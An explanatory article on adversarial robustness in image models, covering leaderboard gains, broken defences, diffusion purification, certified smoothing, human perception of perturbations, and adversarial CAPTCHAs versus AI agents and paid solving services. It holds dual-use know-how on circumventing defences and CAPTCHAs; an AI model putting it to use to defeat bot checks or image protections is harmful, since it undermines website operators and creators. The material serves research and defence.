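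Robustness also depends on how the change is measured. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports tests of ten networks under several norms, in which accuracy under the worst norm was on average 23.5 points lower. Colour shifts differ even more from what these networks train on. Xie, He and Fang (2026), in *TaFD*, describe a CIFAR-100 network that kept 25.5% accuracy under small pixel changes but only 2.9% under an attack that altered the picture's overall colours. Another defence scored 30.3% against colour shifts but only 4.7% against pixel changes. Their own method, which guesses the type of attack and processes the image accordingly, scored 37.4% and 13.6%. Scale seems to help. Wang and colleagues trained only against maximum-norm changes, yet their largest network kept 70.4% accuracy under Euclidean changes of up to 2.

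Synthetic training data may inflate the scores of the top-ranked defences. *Rethinking RobustBench* (2025) found that some synthetic images closely resemble the benchmark's test images, and that training on the most similar 1% gave about as much robustness as training on the full set. Part of the recent gain may therefore disappear on new images.

Another doubt points the other way. Bartoldson and colleagues trained 233 combinations of network and dataset and fitted a formula to the results:

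loss = *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ + *E*

*N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training images and *E* is the loss that remains however large both become. The fit implies that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. Reaching that level by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024.

Some of the missing 10% may be due to flaws in the benchmark. Three members of the team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the best network got wrong, and the team concluded that 727 no longer clearly showed the labelled object. Without those images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.5% instead of 73.7%. The three human judges were a small panel with a stake in the result, but the problem matters for small pictures, where a change of 8/255 can be enough to make a blurry horse look like something else.

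### Defences that only hid the gradient

Many published defences worked only because the standard attacks couldn't find a useful gradient. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner called this "obfuscated gradients" and described three ways it happens. A defence may include a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding. It may act randomly, so that a gradient computed on one run is wrong for the next. Or it may pass the image through so many stages that the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes.

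Attackers can get around each kind of obfuscated gradient. If a defence includes a step without a slope, the attacker substitutes a simple smooth function when computing the gradient. If it adds randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs. If it uses a long chain of computation, the attacker rewrites the problem in a variable that avoids the chain. The three researchers examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading conference, had just accepted. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly.

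Researchers then began to test their own defences against adaptive attacks, but they often chose weak ones. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences, most of which had already been tested this way. No single method worked against all of them, so the team had to work out which part of each defence was stopping the optimiser.

The leaderboard lists several such cases. One defence keeps only the strongest responses in each layer, which makes the loss jump as the image changes. Its robust accuracy was 18.5% under AutoAttack, and repeating the gradient-free Square attack from 30 starting points reduced that to 7.4%. Four other defences on the list have robust accuracies below 1.5%.

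Additions to an already robust network need equally careful testing. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a network's internal features. Added to Bartoldson and colleagues' network, it seemed to raise robust accuracy from 73.7% to 75.3%, which Bunzel's comparison still lists as the CIFAR-10 record. An adaptive attack that replaced the suppressing step when computing the gradient cut this to 73.1%, below the score of the network without MeanSparse. On another network, MeanSparse seemed to raise robust accuracy from 71.1% to 72.1%, but an adaptive attack cut it to 68.9%. A defence based on differential equations fell from 71.3% to 64.2% when attackers transferred perturbations from the network it was built on.

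Finding these weaknesses used to take an expert days or weeks, but AI systems have begun to do part of the work. In 2023, Carlini supplied the ideas for an attack on AI-Guardian, a defence reported to stop 98% of attacks, and had GPT-4 write the code. The attack cut robust accuracy to 8%. In 2025, he and colleagues built a benchmark to test whether AI agents could break published defences on their own. The best agent succeeded on 75% of the simplified exercises written for students but on only 13% of the defences in researchers' original, untidy code. Agents have become far better at programming since then, so today's would probably score much higher than 13%. Simple diagnostics also catch many of these weaknesses. An automated check in *Auto-ART* flagged 11 of 12 set-ups known to hide their gradients.

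### Cleaning the input

A defender who doesn't want to retrain a network can try to remove the perturbation before the network receives the image. The easiest method is JPEG compression, which discards fine detail. Xie, He and Fang note that such filters are sensitive to their settings and often lower ordinary accuracy. The filters also do little against an attacker who expects them, and typical compression barely weakened Jia and colleagues' attack on commercial models.

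Generative models can clean inputs more thoroughly. Defense-GAN, from the University of Maryland, used a network trained to produce realistic pictures and replaced each input with the closest picture the network could generate. Communications of the ACM reports that it resisted attack until another team beat it with larger-scale distortions. The generator removed fine noise but reproduced those larger distortions.

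Diffusion models, the kind behind many image generators, can do the same job better. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into a picture in many small denoising steps. To clean an image *x*, the defender first mixes it with random noise, *z*:

√*a* · *x* + √(1 − *a*) · *z*

The number *a* lies between 0 and 1. A smaller *a* means more noise, which hides more of the perturbation but also destroys more of the picture. The diffusion model then removes the noise, and the classifier receives the cleaned picture. Since the classifier needs no retraining, the same diffusion model can protect many networks. A scraper can use the same method to remove protective perturbations from pictures.

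When Weili Nie and colleagues introduced this method in 2022, they measured about 70% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the record for adversarial training at the time. But an attacker needs the gradient through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory, so the early tests used approximations. Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim attacked the method more carefully in 2023, and its robust accuracy fell below 50%.

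Andre Kassis and colleagues (2025) found another flaw in the tests: they cleaned each attacked image only once. The added noise is random, so the same image may pass on one attempt and fail on the next. If the classifier is right after 70% of cleanings and the attacker can submit the image ten times, the chance that it is right every time is 0.7¹⁰, or under 3%. A majority vote over several cleanings helped, but Kassis and colleagues broke that version too.

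### A guarantee within a radius

Some methods prove that no attack up to a certain size can succeed, which gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. One small network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has a provable robust accuracy of 32.2%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.6%, so the true value lies between the two. This guarantee comes with an ordinary accuracy of only 44.7%.

Randomised smoothing scales better, because it treats the network as a black box. The defender takes an image, makes many copies with different random noise of standard deviation *σ*, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If the network gives that answer on a share *p* of noisy copies, and *p* is more than half, then no perturbation with a Euclidean norm below this radius can change the result:

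radius = *σ* · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function. For a share *p* of the area under a bell curve, it gives the point with that share to its left, measured in standard deviations from the centre. For *p* = 0.99 it is 2.33, so with *σ* = 0.5 the radius is about 1.16, with each colour value running from 0 to 1.

The formula comes from the worst case, a classifier with a flat decision boundary. Only noise at right angles to that boundary can push an image across it. If 99% of noisy copies stay on the right side, the image must be 2.33 standard deviations from the boundary, or 1.16 when the standard deviation is 0.5. Moving the image half that distance towards the boundary lowers the share to about 88%, and the attacker must move it the full distance to lower the share to 50%. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that no other boundary lets the attacker succeed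 with a smaller change.

The defender has to estimate a cautious lower limit for *p* from a sample. Even if 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that *p* is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23. With 100,000 copies, the radius rises to 1.9. The network also has to recognise pictures under heavy noise, which lowers its accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of test images.

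A radius of 1.16 covers only very small changes to an image. Changing a single pixel from black to white moves three colour values by 1 each, a Euclidean change of 1.73, which is outside the guarantee. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture, the radius allows each value to change by about three-quarters of one step out of 255. The usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 per value allows a Euclidean change of up to 6.1. Guaranteeing that radius with 100,000 copies would take noise with a standard deviation of 1.6, more than the whole range from black to white, and no network could recognise anything in the result.

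Patches, rotations, crops and colour shifts also usually exceed the radius within which a smoothed classifier's answer is guaranteed to stay the same. That answer can still be wrong. If the classifier mistakes a kettle for a teapot, it will make the same mistake on every image within the radius.

### Steady gains, exposed products

Defences have clearly improved on a fixed benchmark. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44.0% with Mądry and colleagues' method to 59.5% in 2019, 65.9% in 2020, 71.1% in 2023 and 73.7% in 2024, and these scores have held up through years of attempts to lower them. Robust accuracy on ImageNet rose faster once researchers could train larger networks. Wang and colleagues raised it by more than 11 points in one step and found no sign that the gains were levelling off.

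Results for deployed products are less encouraging, since perturbations computed on public models still mislead commercial ones. Zhang and colleagues needed only basic PGD, an attack from 2017. However, Jia and colleagues used a perturbation budget four times that of the ImageNet leaderboard. Benchmark networks also sort pictures into fixed categories, whereas a vision-language model can make a mistake in any sentence it writes.

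Both records can be true because the gains come from a kind of training that commercial models might not use. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compared image encoders inside a vision-language model. With ordinary CLIP, the model's score on one task fell from 75.5 to 28.4 under an attack of strength 4/255. With an encoder trained by Wang and colleagues' method, it fell from 72.4 to 57.8.

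On those figures, the robust encoder scores three points lower on ordinary pictures and 29 points higher on attacked ones, so its average is better only if attackers have altered more than about one picture in ten. The operator of a price-tracking bot probably meets far fewer than that, and would benefit from the robust encoder only if an occasional targeted mistake did much more harm than an ordinary error.

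## How these failures compare with human perception

Adversarial examples led many researchers to doubt that deep networks see pictures in anything like the way people do. *Why deep-learning AIs are so easy to fool*, a 2019 feature by Douglas Heaven in *Nature*, discussed this doubt. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, told Heaven that there were "no fixes for the fundamental brittleness of deep neural networks". The feature used "brittle" for several different failures. Its examples included doctored pixels, rotated objects, and an unaltered photograph of a dragonfly that a classifier labelled a manhole cover.

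A worst-case perturbation is a change that an attacker has searched for, while a naturally odd input, such as a chair lying on its back or a street in fog, can occur without one. An inconsistent answer is a mistake on an easy question that the same model gets right on another try or when the question is worded slightly differently. A model that handles one of these problems well can handle another badly.

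### What perturbations do to people

Nobody can compute a gradient through a human brain, so researchers compute perturbations on networks and test whether they also fool people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) attacked ten image networks at once, after adding a layer that blurs pictures roughly as the eye does. They allowed pixel values to change by up to 32 out of 255, which people can notice. The 38 participants saw each picture for about 70 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random pattern, and chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog".

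Any added noise makes a briefly shown picture harder to recognise, so as a control the researchers added the same perturbation upside down. This hardly affected the networks. Most participants did worse when the perturbation was the right way up: 22 of 35 with cats and dogs, 16 of 24 with spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 with broccoli and cabbage. In another test, neither label was correct. Participants might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the target label, "dog" in this example, more than half the time, so the perturbation influenced which label they chose as well as making the picture harder to recognise.

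*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) gives an effect size for what appears to be the same data. The perturbation raised the error rate by four to nine percentage points compared with the control, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation. When 50 other people had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, they still made more errors with the perturbation (13.5%) than with the control (8.9%). The perturbation was large, so it may simply have hidden part of the animal.

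The team then tried smaller changes with no time limit. In each of three experiments, about 390 people saw two copies of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given target. The photograph might show an omelette, with one copy perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In this version, the question alternated between the two targets, so a general preference for the sharper copy couldn't explain the result. People chose the copy the networks predicted more often than chance, by 5 to 7 percentage points.

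With perturbations limited to 2/255, people made the choice the perturbation favored 52% of the time, while a network not used to compute it did so 85.3% of the time. The perturbation can influence a choice between two nearly identical pictures, but participants rarely misnamed an altered picture shown on its own, even at 16/255. These results fit the view that perturbations contain real evidence about the target category, and that networks rely on this evidence heavily while people barely use it.

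People may notice a perturbation without being fooled by it. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants looking for signs of tampering flagged 42% of the altered images at a perturbation limit of 16/255, which many attacks on commercial models use, and 27.4% at 8/255.

Researchers have also disagreed about how well people can anticipate a network's label when it confidently classifies an abstract pattern as an object. Zhou and Firestone (2019) concluded in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people often can. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed their data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* When choosing from 48 labels, about 90% of participants beat chance, but participants on average matched the network on only 10% of the pictures, compared with 2% for guessing.

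Dujmović and colleagues then made the wrong options more plausible. For an orange curve that the network called a volcano, people could also choose "lighter", "missile" or "table lamp". Across ten such pictures, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 49.8% when the wrong options were random. Participants had mostly been making educated guesses from colours and simple shapes.

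### Robust networks still sort pictures differently

Adversarial training makes a network rely less on faint patterns, so it might also make the network's categories more like human ones. Some evidence supports this. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) reports, based on brain scans, that robust networks match the brain more closely than ordinary ones do.

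In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on pictures that robust networks classify differently. They used four networks with robust accuracies of 42% to 62% on ImageNet. For each of the six possible pairs, they searched an image generator's inputs for pictures that one network confidently classified as, say, a lion and the other as a garbage truck. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each of the 1,008 images.

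The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time, while the networks' answers predicted it between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The design forced the networks' average to be about 50%, because the two networks in a pair always gave opposite answers and a person who agreed with one disagreed with the other. The useful comparison is therefore between networks, and none did much better than the rest. In the researchers' simulation, a network that sorted the pictures as people do would have scored about 86%, leaving the other three with an average below 40%.

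This constraint does not apply to 17 other robust networks, because none of them helped generate the images. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust of these networks agreed with people no more often than the less robust ones did.

The gap would presumably be smaller on ordinary photographs, since the researchers selected these images to cause disagreement. The result also doesn't contradict the networks' robustness scores, which cover only small changes to real photographs. The generated pictures didn't have to be close to any real photograph.

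### Large changes that leave the answer alone

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, reversed the usual attack. He looked for a large change that keeps the correct answer:

‖*x*′ − *x*‖₂ ≥ *ε*, and the model still labels *x*′ as *y*

Here *ε* is a minimum distance instead of a maximum. Each step lowers the loss for the correct label, and a projection pushes the image back out if it comes too close to the original. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 still assigned the original label with nearly 100% confidence at a distance of 16, where the pictures had become coloured noise. Spread evenly, a distance of 16 would change every colour value by about 74 out of 255.

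Borji showed some of these images to five people, who could also answer "cannot tell". Their accuracy fell from 85% on the original images to 63% at a distance of 5, 37% at 8 and 8% at 16. These figures are rough because there were only 12 to 40 judgements at each distance. Random noise of the same size lowered people's accuracy about as much, so their difficulty is unsurprising. It is odd, though, that the network classifies images with high confidence when people can see almost nothing in them.

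A second network, not used in the attack, still classified 48.5% of the images correctly at a distance of 16, so some of the remaining evidence was useful to more than one network. A network adversarially trained to 45% robust accuracy was just as confident. Such training doesn't penalize a network for keeping its answer when the object has disappeared. The result also fits the finding that networks classify a far larger range of images as "cat" than people would.

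### Odd poses, places and cameras

Networks have improved more on inputs that are merely unusual. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) found that very large networks were "quite robust" to odd poses if they had trained on enough data, in one case 3.6 billion Instagram images.

*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka and Abbas, 2024) reported less favorable results for the networks. People did very well on its set of difficult pictures, but most networks and vision-language models did not. The weak models included GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and SWAG, a network that had done well in 2022. Gemini 1.5 was an exception.

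When Ollikka and Abbas shortened the viewing time, people's accuracy fell to the networks' level, although people and networks made different mistakes. People seem to need extra processing to recognise an object in an odd pose. Elsayed and colleagues had suggested that the brain's feedback connections, which need time to act, may also help people resist perturbations.

Other unusual inputs still cause failures. *ORIC* (2025) reports that leading vision-language models struggled to recognise objects in places where they don't belong. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites tests in which moving the camera cut the success rate of robot-control models built on vision-language models from over 90% to below 30%.

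*GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether models can combine local details into a larger form. On the same 60 items, two people averaged 67%, while GPT-5.5 and two other models scored between 18% and 30%. Whether people or models did better depended on the type of picture. The best model scored 88% on one type, where people averaged 71%, but 18% on another, where people scored 89%. Only seven people took part in the whole study, and stronger models have appeared since.

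### Easy questions, asked again

The best current evidence on consistency comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026), which presents 544 questions that people should find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants. Eighteen models answered each question six times without tools.

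The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. The researchers also calculated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly on four tries each, which requires 16 correct answers. If a model answers one question correctly *c* times out of six, the chance that four of those six tries, picked at random, are all correct is

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. With five correct answers, a question's result is 5/15, or one-third. A group's score is the product of the results for its four questions, so one wrong answer out of 24 lowers it from 100% to 33%. The five best models averaged 85.8% on this measure, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

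The measure is strict, but it also shows that the mistakes are concentrated on particular questions. If the top models' error rate of about 3% applied equally to every try, they would get 16 answers right in a row only about 60% of the time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right, and half from questions it got right only sometimes. Different models often failed on the same variant. In one group of four questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question but rarely made mistakes on the other three.

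An AI judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, and a second judge put the share at 72%. The most common errors were misjudging a position or direction and miscounting objects. Partly hidden or overlapping objects contributed to 16% of the failed cases. An ordinary photo can include such objects, such as a bunch of overlapping keys, without anyone computing a perturbation.

More reasoning helped little with such pictures. Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort raised its consistency score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones.

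These figures don't describe everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. On a single try, people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, fewer than the best models did, and nobody measured people's consistency. People and models differed more clearly by type of question. In the larger pool of candidate questions, people did best on the visual ones, which were the models' weakest area.

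### Is the brittleness fundamental?

Chollet's claim has held up best for worst-case perturbations, which adversarial training still only partly defends against. It has held up less well for unusual poses and easy questions, where larger networks and more training data have removed many of the failures that were typical in 2019.

Chollet also expected that adding reasoning to pattern recognition would help networks with unfamiliar inputs. The results from Humanity's First Exam support him on symbolic tasks but much less on pictures. The deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio instead told Heaven that networks lack a good model of which features matter. His explanation fits the later results better, since Borji's network stayed certain after everything people use to recognise the object was gone.

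Whether people are fundamentally different is harder to establish. Elsayed and colleagues suggested that people with enough time usually resist perturbations because human vision may be more robust, or because it may have weaknesses that attacks computed on networks don't reach. Reznik and colleagues point out that an experimenter can't easily search for the worst image for one particular person. The human experiments therefore measure resistance to attacks transferred from networks, and nobody knows how accurate a person would be under a direct attack.

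## CAPTCHAs built from adversarial images

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that a website uses to admit people and stop programs. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". In the earliest CAPTCHAs, from the late 1990s, visitors typed distorted letters. In later ones they picked out pictures of traffic lights, and in some current ones they rotate an object or rearrange tiles. An online shop might show a CAPTCHA before a search or at checkout when a visitor's requests look like a scraper's.

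Each type of CAPTCHA worked until machine-learning models learned to solve it. Heavier distortion slows the models down, but it also keeps people out. Adversarial examples seemed to avoid this problem because they can mislead a network without confusing a person. Xu, Yan and colleagues call them an "ideal solution" to the conflict between security and usability in *A Survey of Adversarial CAPTCHAs on its History, Classification and Generation* (2023).

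In this use, the website is the attacker and the bot's image model is the target. The website doesn't have to hide the perturbation, since people only need to recognise the picture. But it has to fool the bot almost every time, because a bot that fails can try again. *No Bot Expects the DeepCAPTCHA!* (Osadchy, Hernandez-Castro and colleagues, 2017) sets a limit of 1.5% on how often bots may pass, and limits in other work range from 0.6% to about 5%. At 1.5%, a bot gets through about once in 67 tries, so the website also has to limit attempts.

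### How a designer makes one

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose an image that people recognise easily. The supply has to be practically endless, because a bot can memorise puzzles that repeat.
2. Compute a perturbation that makes several known solvers give wrong answers. The designer can't inspect the bot's own model, so the perturbation has to transfer to it.
3. Run the altered image through filters that a bot might use, such as blurring and smoothing, and check that the solvers still fail.
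4. Show the puzzles to people and check that they still pass. If too many fail, weaken the perturbation and repeat the tests.

Osadchy and her co-authors showed why the third step matters. They used the fast gradient sign method to make a network misread a handwritten digit as an 8. Turning every pixel black or white removed the perturbation, because the original digit contained no grey. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, also worked.

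DeepCAPTCHA uses ImageNet photographs altered with "immutable adversarial noise", a perturbation designed to survive attempts to remove it. The DeepCAPTCHA paper reports that the noise withstood every removal method tested, and that the system compared well with the best earlier CAPTCHAs in both security and ease of use.

### Perturbed digits and photographs

*Adversarial CAPTCHAs* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2019; journal version 2022) describes a larger system called aCAPTCHA, which generates text and image puzzles and tests them against nine solvers. The researchers added as much perturbation as people would tolerate. Since they didn't need the smallest possible change, they stopped the optimisation early to save time.

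For text, they described each image as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns and altered those instead of individual pixels. They left the coarsest patterns alone, so the digits stayed readable, but the edges of the strokes changed. A filter that removes grey specks can't restore an edge that has moved. In one test, a solver's success rate fell from 95.9% on ordinary digits to zero on the altered ones.

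For photographs, the result depended on which network the designer used as the surrogate. GoogLeNet, VGG and ResNet-50 each recognised between 52% and 64% of the ordinary pictures, and none of the pictures altered to fool that same network. When VGG was the surrogate, the other two recognised at most 3.1% of the altered pictures, but ResNet-50 recognised up to 26.2% when the surrogate was GoogLeNet. A designer who picks a poor surrogate would therefore miss the 1.5% limit by a wide margin. Shi and colleagues reported that people found the altered puzzles about as easy to use as ordinary ones.

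### Patches and decoys

*Capture the Bot* (Hitaj, Hitaj and colleagues, 2020) uses changes that people can see. Its puzzle shows nine pictures and asks the user to select, for example, every flagpole. The real flagpoles carry adversarial patches that networks classify as a camera or a hammer, while the other pictures carry patches that networks classify as a flagpole. A bot therefore misses the right pictures and selects wrong ones. A second version includes abstract patterns that have no meaning to people but that networks confidently classify as the requested object.

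The researchers optimised each patch or pattern on five networks and tested it on a sixth. The patterns fooled the sixth network about 70% of the time. Patches succeeded almost every time once they spanned about 60% of the picture's width and height, or about 36% of its area.

These networks normally classify more than 80% of individual pictures correctly, and the patches reduced that to almost zero. A bot that classifies each picture correctly 80% of the time would get all nine right in only 13% of puzzles, if its mistakes were independent.

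In a test with 113 people, the pass rate was 96.5% with abstract patterns, 86% with patches and 92.3% with both. Many participants found the puzzles easier than ordinary ones because they could dismiss the strange pictures immediately.

Hitaj and colleagues point out that a bot could use the same shortcut by training one classifier to discard the abstract patterns and a second to identify the remaining pictures. They suggest perturbing the real photographs as well, so that the first classifier can't tell them from the patterns.

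### Filtering and retraining

A solver's easiest countermeasure is to filter the image. In the experiments with aCAPTCHA, smoothing raised ResNet-50's success rate on the pictures made with GoogLeNet from 26.2% to 33.1%. On altered digits, smoothing the image and then converting it to black and white let one solver succeed up to 38.5% of the time.

Retraining the solver works better than defensive distillation. Shi and colleagues assumed that the solver's owner knows the puzzles contain adversarial perturbations but not which method or network produced them. The owner makes similar examples with other networks and trains the solver on those. This raised success on altered digits from zero to between 21% and 49%, depending on the perturbation and the training variant. Defensive distillation recovered only 5% to 7%.

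Adversarial training has this effect even though it leaves networks far from fully robust, because a solver doesn't need to be right every time. At 49% accuracy, it gets through in about two attempts on average. The solver's owner would probably do better by collecting and labeling real puzzles from the website to train it on, since these contain the actual perturbations.

The website can respond by computing new perturbations against retrained solvers, and the solver's owner can then retrain again. Each round takes work from both sides, but the website must also keep its puzzles readable to people.

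### Illusions instead of noise

With vision-language models, a bot no longer needs a classifier trained for each type of puzzle. Ding, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *IllusionCAPTCHA*, argue that adversarial noise often fails to transfer to these models and that models with better vision can overcome it. Their CAPTCHA hides the answer in an optical illusion instead.

An image generator blends a simple picture, such as a famous landmark or the word "sun", into a scene such as a forest. A person sees the hidden shape in the light and dark areas, while a model tends to describe the trees. The designers generate 50 versions and keep the one with the lowest measured similarity to the hidden picture. This is a looser kind of adversarial design, because the designers don't use a solver's gradient to compute a perturbation.

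The user then chooses among four descriptions. One names the hidden content, and the other three describe the scenery, some at length to attract a language model. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro failed all 30 puzzles and always chose the option the designers had predicted. Random guessing would have succeeded about a quarter of the time, so the long descriptions had systematically misled the models. Of 23 people, 20 passed on the first attempt and two on the second.

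Three of the four options describe the scenery, so a bot built for this multiple-choice format can pick the odd one out without analyzing the picture. This test didn't cover that weakness.

Noise may also deserve another test. Jia and colleagues' perturbations misled recent commercial models on about two-thirds of images. If a model read the other third correctly, it would pass a one-picture puzzle a third of the time, which would make the puzzle useless. It would pass a four-picture puzzle only about 1.2% of the time, assuming independent mistakes. Their test measured whether a model described a chosen target, so it only roughly indicates how a CAPTCHA would perform.

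### Puzzles that depend on interaction

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) began *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* by testing AI agents on existing puzzle types. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle that asked them to select an animal. They also solved 80% to 90% of "Bingo" puzzles, in which the user swaps two tiles to complete a row. Such a puzzle breaks down into small steps that an agent can check one at a time.

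The team then designed 27 new types. Some ask the user to count holes, follow a die as it rolls along a path or work out how a box folds. Others show shapes that appear only while dots are moving, so no single screenshot contains the answer. The team kept a type only if Gemini 3 Flash solved fewer than 30% of trial puzzles and people solved more than 90%. A program generates the puzzles for nearly all of the types, so a website would not run out of them.

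People solved 98.8% of the final puzzles, taking 31 seconds on average. The best agent, which used GPT-5.2, solved 5.9%, and the other five solved between 0.9% and 3.2%. Three of the six agents still exceeded the 1.5% limit used for DeepCAPTCHA.

Many failures involved actions as well as vision. In a jigsaw puzzle, for example, an agent examined the right area but pressed "Submit" without dragging the piece. Giving Gemini 3 Flash more reasoning raised its score only from 0.6% to 3.2%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0%, 1.5% and 4.4% with three different agent programs, so better software around the same model could close part of the gap. The models are also about a year old, and newer ones may do much better.

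Liu and colleagues argue that attacks on these puzzles would be prohibitively expensive. Testing GPT-5.2 cost $3,122, and models with heavy reasoning took 16 to 77 minutes per puzzle. But testing Gemini 3 Flash cost only $6.50. If that covered all 519 puzzles in the main test set, each success cost about 40 cents, which is too much for most scraping but not for buying scarce concert tickets.

In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness using ten types of simulated CAPTCHA. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% on clean pages and 62% of harder versions. The researchers also checked whether the clicks and drags were consistent with solving the puzzle. On the eight types with this check, Claude's score fell from 88% to 24%, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 45%. A website that records how visitors reach the answer can therefore stop some agents that answer correctly.

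### What companies have deployed

Arkose Labs, which sells CAPTCHAs to other companies, describes a technique called "Adversarial Image Generation" on an undated product page. The company computes perturbations on several models at once, trains models on the altered images and then computes new perturbations against those models. In its example puzzle, the user looks for hands showing a total of four fingers. Solvers' success rate fell from 8% on the old images to about 3% on the altered ones.

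This is a vendor's claim, and Arkose Labs tested only models it had trained itself. The company reports no human pass rate for the altered images. The improvement is also smaller than those in the academic papers because the puzzle was already difficult. A bot would need about 33 attempts per success instead of 12 or 13.

The evidence that other companies use adversarial images is even weaker. A blog post from the cloud-computing company Lambda suggests that Google's reCAPTCHA might add adversarial noise to its pictures, but the author only proposed a test and had not run it.

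*Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 academic adversarial CAPTCHAs, including DeepCAPTCHA, aCAPTCHA, Capture the Bot, IllusionCAPTCHA and Next-Gen CAPTCHAs, and found no evidence that any had been in sustained operation. Half had only laboratory evidence, while the rest had some external evidence, such as a study with human users. Only IllusionCAPTCHA and Next-Gen CAPTCHAs had been tested against multimodal models.

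By the survey's count, only five of the 16 had been tested against a solver that adapted to the protection. That count seems slightly low because it omits aCAPTCHA, even though the 2019 version includes retraining experiments. Still, most of the reported solver failures come from programs that did not adapt to the protection.

### How well solvers do on deployed puzzles

Several recent studies measured success on CAPTCHAs that websites use, which may or may not contain adversarial images. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (2026) reports a test of a specialised AI solver on Google's live demonstration page. *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026) compares general models such as GPT-5.4 with models trained to solve CAPTCHAs, using puzzles from several companies. For *Broken Gates* (2026), Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues set up their own web pages with commercial CAPTCHAs and tested seven paid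 solving services, some of which use human workers.

| Puzzle | Solver | Success |
|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA v2, live | Specialised AI solver | 100 of 100 sessions; 87.9% at the first attempt |
| reCAPTCHA v2, live | Seven paid services | 100% for each |
| hCaptcha, easy setting, live | Two paid services | 100% for each |
| hCaptcha, hard setting, live | Two paid services | 58% and 100% |
| hCaptcha benchmark | Best AI system tested | 70% |
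| Three Arkose puzzle types, benchmark | Best AI system on each type | 38% to 51% |

AI has improved quickly on these puzzles. In the IllusionCAPTCHA study, GPT-4o solved only 40% to 50% of reCAPTCHA pictures and 40% to 43% of hCaptcha ones. The Arkose puzzles remain harder, but a 38% success rate is far above any rate CAPTCHA designers consider safe. In *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents*, specially trained models beat general ones on several Arkose types, so scores for general models can understate the threat.

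General-purpose browser agents are less consistent. Ousat and colleagues found that the agents that passed hCaptcha and reCAPTCHA v2 puzzles mostly had a specialised solver built in. Other agents located the puzzle but couldn't complete it. Perplexity's Comet browser refused to fill in the login forms, so we can't judge its ability from its failures.

### Paying people to solve them

The paid services matter most for adversarial CAPTCHAs, because a perturbation designed not to affect people does nothing against a human worker. The bot's owner sends the puzzle to a service and receives proof that a person or program has solved it. Ousat and colleagues report prices from $0.10 to $5.00 per thousand puzzles. If a scraper met a new puzzle on each of 10,000 product pages, solving them all would cost its owner between $1 and $50.

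CAPTCHA-solving services don't reveal how they solve each puzzle. Some returned answers to the simpler challenges in under ten seconds, which suggests automation. Others took 40 seconds or more, which is consistent with human workers or a real browser. If an adversarial CAPTCHA defeated the automated services, customers could switch to the slower ones.

Slower puzzles can still make it more expensive to hire people to solve them. At 31 seconds each, a thousand Next-Gen puzzles would take a person almost nine hours, so a service that relied on human workers would probably have to charge more than $5 for them. But the website's own visitors would also have to spend 31 seconds on each puzzle.

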